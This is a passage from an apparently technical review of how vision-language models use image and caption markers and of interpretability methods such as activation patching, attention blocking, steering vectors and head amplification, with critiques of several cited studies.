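The models used both labels and content, so the results fit neither column. Removing the markers brought selectivity on caption questions close to zero in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and below zero in InternVL3-14B, so these models could not find the caption from content alone. But when swapped labels contradicted the content, the models relied more on the content, which a purely label-based mechanism would ignore. Content had the most influence when the two sources were very different.

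Content is a strong cue because image tokens and text tokens have very different vectors. Image tokens are also more similar to each other than caption tokens are, with an average cosine similarity of 0.33 between two image tokens and 0.10 between two caption tokens. This may be one reason why captions depend more on their label. A model can identify the image as the only stretch of image tokens in the prompt, whereas a caption consists of ordinary words, like the question and the instructions around it.

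### "Text", "caption" and "document"

The effect of removing or swapping the markers also depends on what the question calls the text. Hua and colleagues compared prompts that called the same kind of short passage "text", "caption" or "document". In Gemma-3-12B, removing or swapping the markers had little effect with "text" but greatly reduced selectivity with "caption" and "document". The results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B were similar, although InternVL3 also lost some selectivity with "text".

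Hua and colleagues infer that models associate each word with a typical kind of input. Any string of words is text, with or without a label, but a single unlabelled sentence doesn't look much like a document. They add that real documents often contain pictures, so the word "document" distinguishes a passage from an image less clearly than "text" does.

The word "caption" is also ambiguous. A caption describes an image, so a model that is asked what is in the caption and finds no text labelled as one might reasonably write a caption for the photograph. The judge would count this as an answer from the wrong source, which could explain why InternVL3's selectivity fell below zero and not only to zero. "Caption" can also refer to writing inside the picture. In one published example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked about the caption and gave a slogan that appeared on the front of a building in the photograph.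 Some of the apparent preference for the image on caption questions may therefore be a misunderstanding of the request.

### Labels between several images

Two images have the same content type, so a model can't use type to tell them apart, and labels should matter more in a prompt with several images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, removed the image tags from multi-image prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Accuracy on Mantis, a set of questions about several images, fell from 59.9 to 53.5 per cent. Replacing the tags with another special token gave 53.9 per cent, so an arbitrary token at the boundary was hardly better than none. The paper's text describes the loss as about ten points, but its figures give about six. The model still kept most of its accuracy, perhaps because it could also use the order and content of the images,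 or because some questions don't require keeping the images apart.

The same study suggests how a label could spread to the content beside it. Tokens in each image attended strongly to that image's own tag, so every token in the third image, for example, received a large share of the same vector from the third tag. This contribution was about 15 times that of the second tag and 30 times that of the first. Lee and colleagues describe this as tagging the image.

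They then strengthened the tags by multiplying their vectors by a constant greater than 1 in the first four layers, and accuracy rose to 63.1 per cent. Two controls support a specific role for the tags. Strengthening the first token of the prompt, which also attracts a lot of attention, gave only 60.4 per cent, and strengthening a substitute token in the tags' positions gave 53.0 per cent. Strengthening the tags in layers 10 to 13 instead changed nothing.

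### Restoring the content but not the labels

If labels do spread in this way, deleting a marker after the model has processed the content should do less harm than deleting it at the start. Hua and colleagues tested this with what they call the freeze-remove condition:

1. Run the prompt with its markers intact and store the activations at the image and caption tokens.
2. Run the prompt again without the markers.
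3. In the second run, overwrite the activations at the image and caption tokens with the stored ones and hold them fixed.
4. Let the model answer, and compare its selectivity with that of a run in which the markers were simply absent.

In the second run, the question tokens have no markers to attend to, only content that the model processed while the markers were present. Selectivity would stay as low as after plain removal if the label information had remained at the marker positions, and would recover completely if the model had copied all of it to the content tokens.

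Restoring the activations partly recovered selectivity. On caption questions, it rose from near zero to about 0.6 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, meaning the share of valid answers taken from the caption rose from about half to about 80 per cent. In InternVL3-14B, the restored activations only made selectivity less negative. Selectivity also improved on image questions, but much less.

The two sets of content activations differ only because of the markers, so the gain is good evidence that label information reaches the content tokens. Recovery may be only partial because the question tokens normally read some of the information directly from the markers, or because the stored activations come from a slightly longer prompt and the model uses them less well in a shorter one. Partial recovery therefore gives a rough minimum for how much label information the content tokens carry. A useful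 further test would be to store activations from a run with swapped markers. These activations should lower selectivity if the content tokens carry the label itself, and not just some general benefit of having markers in the prompt.

The result also limits what marker ablations can show at later layers. Once the content tokens carry the label, overwriting the marker would have little effect even if the model had relied on the marker at earlier layers.

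### Vectors trained to reverse the sources

Hua and colleagues also searched for the most effective way to make a model confuse its sources. They added one trained vector, δ₁, to the image's stretch of the prompt and another, δ₂, to the caption's stretch, at a single layer:

new activation = old activation + δ

One version applied the vectors at the marker positions, and the other applied them to the image and caption tokens. Training started with the vectors at zero and used 4,000 examples. When the question asked about the image, the target was the answer the model normally gave about the caption, and vice versa. The researchers tested the vectors on 100 new examples and repeated the training with three random seeds.

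In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, vectors at the markers pushed selectivity close to −1 across a wide range of early and middle layers, so nearly every valid answer described the source the question had not asked about. Swapping the actual markers had a much weaker effect. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors stopped working by the middle layers, while in InternVL3-14B they worked over a wider range of layers before fading. This fits the freeze-remove result, since changing the label should matter less once later processing has used it.

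To check whether the position mattered, Hua and colleagues trained vectors in the same way at the first and last tokens of the prompt, which belong to neither source. These vectors also caused substantial confusion in InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, particularly in early layers, but less in Gemma-3-12B. The marker vectors had the strongest effect in most layers of all three models.

This comparison favours the markers, because each control trained one vector at one position, while the marker version trained two and could treat the image and the caption differently. A fairer control would add two vectors to pairs of unrelated positions. Still, training succeeded at the first token, which does not identify either source, so training can evidently produce this confusion from a position that does not normally carry that information.

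The vectors also damaged the models' language, and many altered answers were missing words, often nouns, as in "A of food on table" from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Hua and colleagues suggest that the vectors disturbed activations that the models also need to write fluently. They present the experiment as a search for the positions where intervention works best and do not claim to have isolated a direction that represents modality.

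### A mechanism in normal use or an exploitable direction

Training can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when an experimenter copies one direction of an activation from one run into another. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. Changing the second number would change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activation is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B.

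Copying A's whole activation into the run on B gives (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the answer stays the same. Suppose the experimenter instead copies only the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the copy adds √2 × v = (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1 and the answer changes, although neither prompt sets it to 1. An optimiser rewarded for changing the answer will tend to find such a direction.

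Comparing the result with copying the whole activation is therefore a useful check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, applied this check to text-only models using distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that copying along it produces a chosen answer. At 4,630 sites in six models, copying the whole activation had no clear effect, but copying along the trained direction had an effect, usually small, at 4,300 of them. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole activation. Their figures do not carry over to the vectors of Hua and colleagues, which are added rather than copied. But the concern applies at least as strongly to those vectors, because a copied component can be no longer than the natural difference between two runs, while the training objective sets no such limit on an added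 vector.

It is unclear how often real models have such unused routes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four text-only models, using units that were inactive on every test prompt. When the planted routes drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes on the task of choosing between "he" and "she" depended mainly on those routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that such out-of-range activity accounted for at most 0.8 per cent of successes. But they found candidate routes in Qwen2.5-7B, where it accounted for about 30 per cent of successes on subject–verb agreement when they kept the search away from the directions that normally carry the information. Their check can miss routes in which every unit stays within its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations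 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also found that common interventions produce off-distribution activations, which are sometimes harmless and sometimes activate hidden pathways.

The swap is the closest thing to a natural reference for the markers, because it uses tokens that appear in the model's normal input. It had a much smaller effect than the trained vectors. Some of this difference is expected, since the swap leaves the content cues intact, while the vectors may override them. But the trained vectors show only how far an outside signal can push the model from those positions, so the evidence that models normally use the markers comes from removal, swapping and the freeze-remove test.

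### When the closing tag carries the image

A marker may also hold the evidence itself. Under causal attention, a marker after the image can attend to every image token, and later text can attend to the marker. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) tested whether text gets its image information from this one position. It compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both, with four models built on existing language models.

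They blocked attention from the text to chosen positions by setting those attention weights to zero. The table gives scores for answering questions (VQAv2) and writing captions (MS-COCO), where higher is better. The last column gives the scores with all the image tokens blocked but the end-of-image token still available.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
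|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking the single end-of-image token did more harm than blocking all the image tokens. Serra and colleagues write that this token also mattered more than the image tokens in Emu3, but for Emu3 this holds only for captions, not for questions. Blocking the token after the image did almost no harm in LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus or VILA-U.

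LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero probably overstates how much it depends on the image tokens. With their image tokens blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39, presumably by guessing from the wording of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision got nothing right, probably because it had stopped giving usable answers.

Serra and colleagues also copied the end-of-image activation from a run on a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another. At the best layers, the first animal's name became more probable than the second's in about 90 per cent of cases for Chameleon and 75 per cent for Emu3. The same copying had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. In the two natively multimodal models, the end-of-image token is therefore nearly sufficient for naming the animal, as well as important for captions.

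Training can remove this bottleneck. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image token. Performance with the token blocked then approached normal performance, whereas ordinary fine-tuning didn't close the gap. They suggest that the bottleneck comes from training on both modalities from scratch, generating images as well as text, and using an image encoder that captures local detail more than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three features, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

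Removing the closing tag from a conflict prompt would therefore test something different in Chameleon than in a LLaVA-style model. In Chameleon it would remove much of the image evidence along with the label, so a shift towards the text would not show that the model could no longer distinguish its sources. Serra and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Gemma 3, the models with image tags in the study by Hua and colleagues. In that study, restoring the content activations helped caption questions much more than image questions, which makes a similar bottleneck less likely in those models. If the image tags had carried most of the image information, removing them should have harmed the image questions most.

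## Patching activations at image and text positions

Activation patching changes the model's internal activations instead of removing, moving or relabelling evidence in the input. The experimenter copies activations from one run into another, and can repeat this for any layer and any group of positions. Serra and colleagues used it on the end-of-image token. If the copy changes the answer, the answer depends on something those positions held at that layer.

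### The procedure and the recovery formula

The experimenter chooses two prompts of equal length that lead to different answers, a layer, and a set of positions. The test then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its vectors at the chosen layer and positions.
2. Run the model on the receiving prompt and record the score.
3. Run the receiving prompt again, overwrite the vectors at the chosen layer and positions with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.
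4. Record the new score and compare it with the scores of the two unaltered runs.

Many papers call the source run "clean" and the receiving run "corrupted". The usual measure is the share of the gap between them that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − receiving) / (source − receiving)

Suppose the source prompt has a log-odds score of +2, the receiving prompt has −2, and the patched run has +1. Recovery is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the receiving prompt's score, and 1 means that it reproduced the source run's score.

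The ratio exaggerates tiny changes when the source and receiving scores are close together. Like the log-odds score, it also doesn't detect general damage to the model, so a patch that brought the score to 0 by breaking the model would count as a recovery of 0.5.

Some studies count changed answers instead, which misses any patch that moves the score without changing its sign. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses both measures. It also patches in both directions, so each prompt serves once as the source and once as the receiver.

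Two patches always give a recovery of 1 in a standard model. The first copies every position at any one layer, so the later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run. The second copies only the last position after the last layer, and the model computes its answer from that vector alone. These patches are useful for checking that the code works, but they can't show where the model holds its evidence.

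### Patching detects only what differs

Copying a vector from one run to the other changes nothing if the vector is identical in both. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of a model that depend on which leader is named, but not the parts that register that the answer should be a country, however important they are, because those parts do the same thing in both runs.

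For a conflict prompt, the choice of pair therefore determines which positions can show an effect. The table is for a causal model and a prompt with the image first, then the caption, then the question. Each cell shows when the vectors at the corresponding positions can differ between the two runs.

| The prompts differ in | Image positions | Caption positions | Question and last positions |
|---|---|---|---|
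| The image | From the start | After taking up image content | After taking up image or caption content |
| The caption | Never | From the start | After taking up caption content |
| The question | Never | Never | From the start |

In the sky example, a pair that differs only in whether the caption describes a gray or a blue sky must give a recovery of exactly 0 at the image positions in every layer, even if the model uses the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the image fixed and changes whether the prompt directs the model to the image or to its prior knowledge. Its patches trace how the model chooses between those two sources, but not how it recognises the object's colour.

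### Noise, matched words and matched images

An experimenter can also make the second prompt by damaging the first. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of doing this in text-only models. Gaussian noise adds large random values to the vectors of the key words. Matched token replacement replaces those words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

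In an experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, researchers restored the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, such as a landmark. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with matched replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched replacement gave the more concentrated result.

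Part of the difference comes from what the inputs in each pair have in common. Both landmark prompts concern the city of a famous building, so a patch between them traces only which building it is. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a building, and a patch can raise the score by restoring that information. The Colosseum prompt also provides a competing answer, "Rome", which noise does not.

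Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it off-distribution activations. In a task about names, one early attention head that normally helps appeared to hurt performance under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. The strength of the noise also matters, since according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still find the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than the usual level.

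In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) extended matched replacement to images. They took pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. The question offers both options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?". For the text version, they kept the photograph and replaced both options with wrong ones of the same token length.

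With matched images, feed-forward modules in the early and middle layers had large effects in both models they tested, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. With Gaussian noise on the image, only the last layer stood out. When they used an image generator to edit one property of a photograph, the results in BLIP closely resembled those from the matched photographs. This agreement is useful evidence because real photographs of a puppy and a goat also differ in background and pose. They also argue for matched images on the grounds that earlier work on language models found the middle layers important, but this argument is weaker because it means judging the method by whether it gives the expected answer.

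They also infer that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text, because patching single attention heads changed the logit difference by up to 20 per cent after an image replacement and 6 per cent after a text replacement. But the image replacement changed a single property of a picture, while the text replacement changed both answer options, so the sizes of the two changes are not matched. The text was also a question, not evidence for an answer.

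Researchers still use noise despite these objections. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models from four families. It adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. A component that scores well in this test may carry the object's identity, or it may only help the model process any normal image.

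### Blue bananas and yellow bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) patched whole groups of positions. They studied conflicts between an image and prior knowledge in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. A typical image shows a blue banana, with the question "What color is the banana?". The model can answer "blue" from the image or "yellow" from prior knowledge. On 493 such images, the altered colour beat the usual one in 58 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

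When a model answers "yellow" for an image of a blue banana, it may have failed to encode the blue, or encoded it but not used it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In the seven models they probed, a linear classifier could read the altered colour from the activations a tenth of the way through the layers, and it was about equally confident whether or not the model answered from the image. The distance between a model's activations for the blue banana and for a normal one was also similar in both cases. The colour is evidently present in the activations even when the model answers incorrectly, but a classifier can read information that the model never uses, so this does not show at what point the model loses it.

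To choose a layer for patching, they used the logit lens at the last position to find where the altered colour overtakes the usual one and stays ahead. On average this happened 36 to 71 per cent of the way through the layers, depending on the model. They then used 100 colour images for each of nine models, leaving out BLIP-2. The source run used the normal image and the receiving run used the altered one. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the altered colour to the usual one.

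| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the last position changed 0 to 1 per cent of the answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the chosen layer causally affects the decision, that visual information is spread across many image tokens, and that text tokens provide no causal information about the decision.

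The first column cannot support the claim about the layer. Copying all positions makes the rest of the run identical to the source run, at least up to the first token of the answer, so any other layer would have given the same 60 to 84 per cent. These figures show how often the model called the altered banana blue and the normal one yellow. They fall short of 100 because some answers were already "yellow" and the normal image sometimes led to a third word. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction in 900 trials, but this is unsurprising, since nothing in a run on a yellow banana favours "blue".

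The source image also supports "yellow" through both what it shows and prior knowledge. A change to "yellow" therefore shows that the answer follows the picture, but not how prior knowledge overrides the picture when it shows a blue banana.

The column for image positions is more informative because its result was not fixed in advance. In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image positions changed almost as many answers as replacing everything. At the chosen layer (layer 12 of 32 in the paper's example for LLaVA-1.5-7B), the colour at the image positions could still determine the answer.

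The result for the last position also applies only to this layer. After the final layer, the same patch would have changed as many answers as copying all positions. At the chosen layer, the logit lens already decoded the altered colour from the last position, but overwriting that vector changed few answers. Later layers must have copied the altered colour back into it from other positions, where it was still present.

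Golovanevsky and colleagues got a different result in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where patching the "Assistant:" marker at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than patching any other position. They tested every layer and measured how much the answer's probability changed, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched around one layer and counted how many answers changed. The claim that last-position patching "does not work" for vision-language models is therefore too broad.

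A later experiment by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also weakens the case for the crossover layer. To push three models towards the image, they computed the average difference between activations for altered and normal images and added it at every position. In InternVL2-8B, adding it at layer 3 corrected 16 of the 293 answers and made 6 others wrong, which raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Adding it at layer 19 did not raise accuracy. They accept that the crossover marks where the decision becomes visible and is a poor place to change it.

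### What the missing effect at text positions means

The paired prompts in this study contain the same question and differ only in the image. Before the first layer, the vectors at the text positions are identical in the two runs, so patching them there has no effect. In later layers, they can differ only because of information from the image. Patching only the text positions therefore measures how much image content has reached them and whether it can change the answer on its own. It cannot measure the influence of the words themselves or of the prior knowledge they call up, because that influence is the same in both runs.

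Even for image content, a count of changed answers can miss a large contribution. Suppose positive scores favour "blue" and negative scores favour "yellow", and the score is +3 with the altered image and −2 with the normal one. Patching either the image positions or the text positions alone lowers the score by 2.5 to +0.5, so the answer stays "blue". Patching both lowers it to −2, and the answer becomes "yellow". Counting changed answers would show no effect for the text positions, although their recovery is (0.5 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.5.

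Something similar seems to have happened in Qwen2-VL-7B. Patching the text positions alone changed no answers, but patching them together with the image positions raised the number of changed answers from 57 to 82. In InternVL2-8B the increase was smaller, from 51 to 63. The text positions therefore contributed in these two models, which contradicts the summary that text tokens have no causal impact.

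Patching text positions at a middle layer may also have only a weak effect, because the image positions still encode the blue banana and later layers can use that information again. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that text positions were enough, but it had replaced the image with noise, so the image did not compete with the patch. Text positions that are enough when the image is uninformative may not be enough when the image contradicts them.

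Most importantly, the banana prompts contain no caption. The image competes instead with the model's prior knowledge, which is stored in its weights and has no positions of its own in the prompt. The table of changed answers therefore cannot show how much a caption would matter. One way to test that would be to keep the photograph of the sky fixed, use a caption about a gray sky in one run and a blue sky in the other, and patch the caption positions. A second pair of runs that changed only the photograph would test the image in the same way. Pan and colleagues come closer to this by patching activations from runs with only one source into prompts that contain both, but the two runs then differ in more than the disputed fact, because one is missing a source.

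### Copying early layers into late ones

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) patched activations between two runs on the same prompt, inserting a model's early-layer activations into its late layers. Most of the prompts asked how many objects were in an image. Since the two runs have the same input, there is no difference in output to recover, so the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far patching moved the output probabilities from those of the normal run. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

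| Model | Image positions | Text positions |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

In PaliGemma-3B, for example, they copied layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, the last three of 18. They conclude that image tokens arrive almost fully processed and barely change, while text tokens need the whole depth of the network. On this view, the model processes the text first and retrieves visual information late.

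Much of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. The text positions include the last position, and overwriting its vector in the final layers with one from layer 4 discards nearly everything the model has computed, regardless of the token type. No later position attends to the image tokens after the final layer, so replacing them at that point cannot affect the next token. The image result is therefore equally compatible with late retrieval and with image content having moved to the text positions much earlier.

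One of their results fits the second possibility better. Copying early image activations into the middle layers of PaliGemma-3B produced a divergence of 0.89, more than four times as large as in the late layers. Another result complicates the account of text. In PaliGemma2-10B, copying text activations from layers 18 to 22 into the final layers lowered the correct answer's logit by only 0.21, compared with 16.70 for activations from layers 2 to 6. The text positions apparently held a usable answer by the middle of the network. Repeating the text patch without the last position would show how much of the collapse comes from the other text tokens.

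### Blocking the route between positions

Attention blocking tests how information moves between positions. As in the test of the end-of-image token, the experimenter stops chosen receiving positions from attending to chosen source positions. The source vectors stay intact, and other positions can still attend to them. As with deletion, the remaining attention weights increase so that they still sum to one.

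Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used this method to trace how information flows from the image to the question to the last position in four LLaVA models. They selected six types of question about photographs, nearly all of which the models answered correctly, and blocked one route at a time in a window of nine layers. They report the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.56 counts as −30 per cent.

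In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question positions from reading the image lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average when the window was around the first few layers. For four of the question types, the probability dropped a second time, by about 21 per cent, around layer 10. The first drop came mostly from blocking patches away from the objects relevant to the question, and the second from blocking patches showing those objects. The model seems to take in the general scene first and the relevant details later. Stopping the last position from reading the question lowered the probability by up to 30 per cent in the middle layers, while stopping it from reading the image directly usually had almost no effect.

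This does not necessarily conflict with the 1 per cent that text positions achieved in LLaVA-1.5-7B, because blocking tests whether a route is necessary on an ordinary question, while the text-only patch tests whether the route's contents are sufficient to outweigh a contradictory image. The banana test also used an open question about an attribute, the one question type for which Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found some direct flow from the image to the last position.

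The number of positions an experimenter blocks can matter as much as which route they block. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) distinguish "lazy" blocking, in which only the token about to produce output cannot read the image, from "total" blocking, in which no token after the image can read it. Lazy blocking still lets image content reach the output token through the positions in between. Their models had to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

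| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, while naming the fruit | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, while naming the fruit | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, during the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

In both 7B models, total blocking lowered accuracy by about 18 points more than lazy blocking, which suggests that the positions in between held much of the image content. In the smallest model, lazy blocking lowered accuracy more. Gupta and colleagues found that under lazy blocking this model more often denied that there was a fruit or took a word from the arithmetic problem, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Those failures come from disruption as well as from missing evidence. Total blocking didn't reduce accuracy to zero, partly because LLaVA-OneVision-7B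 then guessed apple or banana, which was sometimes right, and partly because the Qwen models could correct themselves once the block ended.

### Blocking under a real conflict

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, applied attention blocking to prompts in which an image and a text passage support different answers and an instruction names the source to use. They blocked three layers at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their measure considers only the two competing answers. It takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after blocking and gives it a negative sign if the requested answer lost ground. If that answer's share falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the result is

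−[0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4)] = −0.23

Blocking the route from either source to the instruction tokens had a strong effect, but blocking the direct route from the requested source to the generated answer had little. The important instruction tokens were the words that name the source to use. Their position near the end of the prompt does not explain the effect, because blocking the route from the evidence to other words near the end, such as "Answer the question with a single word", hardly mattered.

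So text positions can be decisive when text and image evidence conflict, although here those positions belong to the instruction, not the evidence. The main analysis covers cases in which the model followed the instruction. Its measure ignores any probability that moves to words other than the two answers, so it would not detect that the model had stopped giving either one. It is also unclear whether the same tokens determine the answer when the prompt doesn't say which source to use.

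Longer answers may give the direct route more weight, because the model can attend to the evidence again with each word it generates. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) blocked attention from the generated words to the video when sound and picture disagreed. The models then described the sound better, especially when attention was blocked in the deeper layers. Gupta and colleagues instead strengthened attention, using prompts whose picture and caption give different spatial relations and whose instruction asks for both. Boosting attention to the image or the caption just as the model began to state that source's relation raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's share of fully correct answers from 21.3 to 49.8 per cent. Boosting attention to the image throughout lowered that share to 8.6 per cent.

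The closest counterpart to a caption experiment is *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), in which a written claim contradicts what a recording reveals about the speaker's tone of voice or identity. Blocking attention from the answer position to the claim recovered none of the correct answers when the model chose from a fixed set. Blocking attention to the claim from every later position recovered the whole effect. Information from the claim had already reached the question and answer options, and the answer position got it from there. If captions behave the same way, patching the caption positions in a late layer would have little effect, even in a model that always follows the caption.

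For free-form answers, blocking the claim throughout generation did reduce how often the model followed the text, from 98 to 15 per cent for tone of voice and from 93 to 28 per cent for identity. A separate measure of the model's capability also fell, from 100 to 37 per cent for tone of voice and from 100 to 80 per cent for identity. Part of the drop in text-following may therefore be due to general damage to the model, particularly for tone of voice.

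## Interventions on layers and attention heads

Patching a whole position replaces everything the model holds there at one layer, but researchers can also intervene on smaller parts. The attention in each layer consists of several heads. Each head computes its own attention weights and adds its own output to the vector:

new vector = old vector + head 1 + … + head *n* + feed-forward output

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, 28 in each of its 28 layers, and L11H14 means head 14 in layer 11. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can scale, delete or replace one head's contribution without editing the others. If models weigh competing sources and respond to instructions, as the prompt experiments suggest, some heads should contribute measurably to that behaviour.

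### Heads that follow the request and heads that favour a source

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* searches for such heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each prompt pairs a photograph with a caption that names a different object, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asks about either the image or the caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick took 100 pairs from Pascal VOC, a collection of object photographs, and asked both questions about each pair. They multiplied one head's output at the last position by a factor α between −10 and 10, where 1 leaves the head unchanged.

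They call a head a router if a larger α improves accuracy on both questions, because it helps the model use whichever source the question is about. For an image promotion head, a larger α improves answers about the image and worsens answers about the caption. A caption promotion head has the opposite effect. They then tested one head of each type on other datasets, with α fixed at 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the five datasets.

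| Head amplified | Pascal VOC: image / caption | CIFAR-10: image / caption | Bird colours: image / caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 / 86.0 | 34.5 / 98.3 | 59.4 / 78.1 |
| Router, L11H14 | 95.2 / 92.3 | 44.5 / 98.1 | 60.8 / 73.2 |
| Image promotion, L19H26 | 96.3 / 55.0 | 47.5 / 90.5 | 63.1 / 43.5 |
| Caption promotion, L13H26 | 73.5 / 96.3 | 24.8 / 99.3 | 40.3 / 95.6 |

The two promotion heads behaved as their names suggest on all five datasets. The evidence for the router is weaker. On CIFAR-10, caption accuracy was already near its maximum, so only image accuracy could improve much. On bird colours, L11H14 acted like a weak image promotion head, gaining 1.4 points on images and losing 4.9 on captions.

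The study reports no comparison with random heads. A search over 784 heads and 21 values of α could find some promising heads by chance, although this is unlikely for the promotion heads because their effects transferred to new datasets. Amplifying a head tenfold is also off-distribution, so it shows what the head can do more than what it normally does. Turning the router down is more informative about normal use, and it made the model choose between the two sources almost at random.

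### Images against prior knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use absurd pictures that contradict a model's prior knowledge. In one example, the picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model continues the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the sentence, LLaVA-NeXT-7B assigns "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. Adding the picture lowers "moon" to 17 per cent and puts "sun" at 26 per cent. Across 436 such examples with pictures, the model favoured the word that matched prior knowledge in only 27 per cent.

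To find the heads involved, they applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position. They selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the knowledge-based word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the image-based word. The image-favouring heads gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the image, compared with 22 per cent for the average head. At the last position, Ortu and colleagues then rescaled

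- the attention to image tokens in the image-favouring heads by 1 − λ
- the attention to text tokens in the knowledge-favouring heads by 1 + λ

Positive values of λ raised the share of knowledge-based answers from 27 to 74 per cent, and negative values lowered it to 16 per cent. In Gemma3-12B the share peaked at 83 per cent. The paper gives the baseline for this model as 24 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. Rescaling 100 random heads in the same way had little effect.

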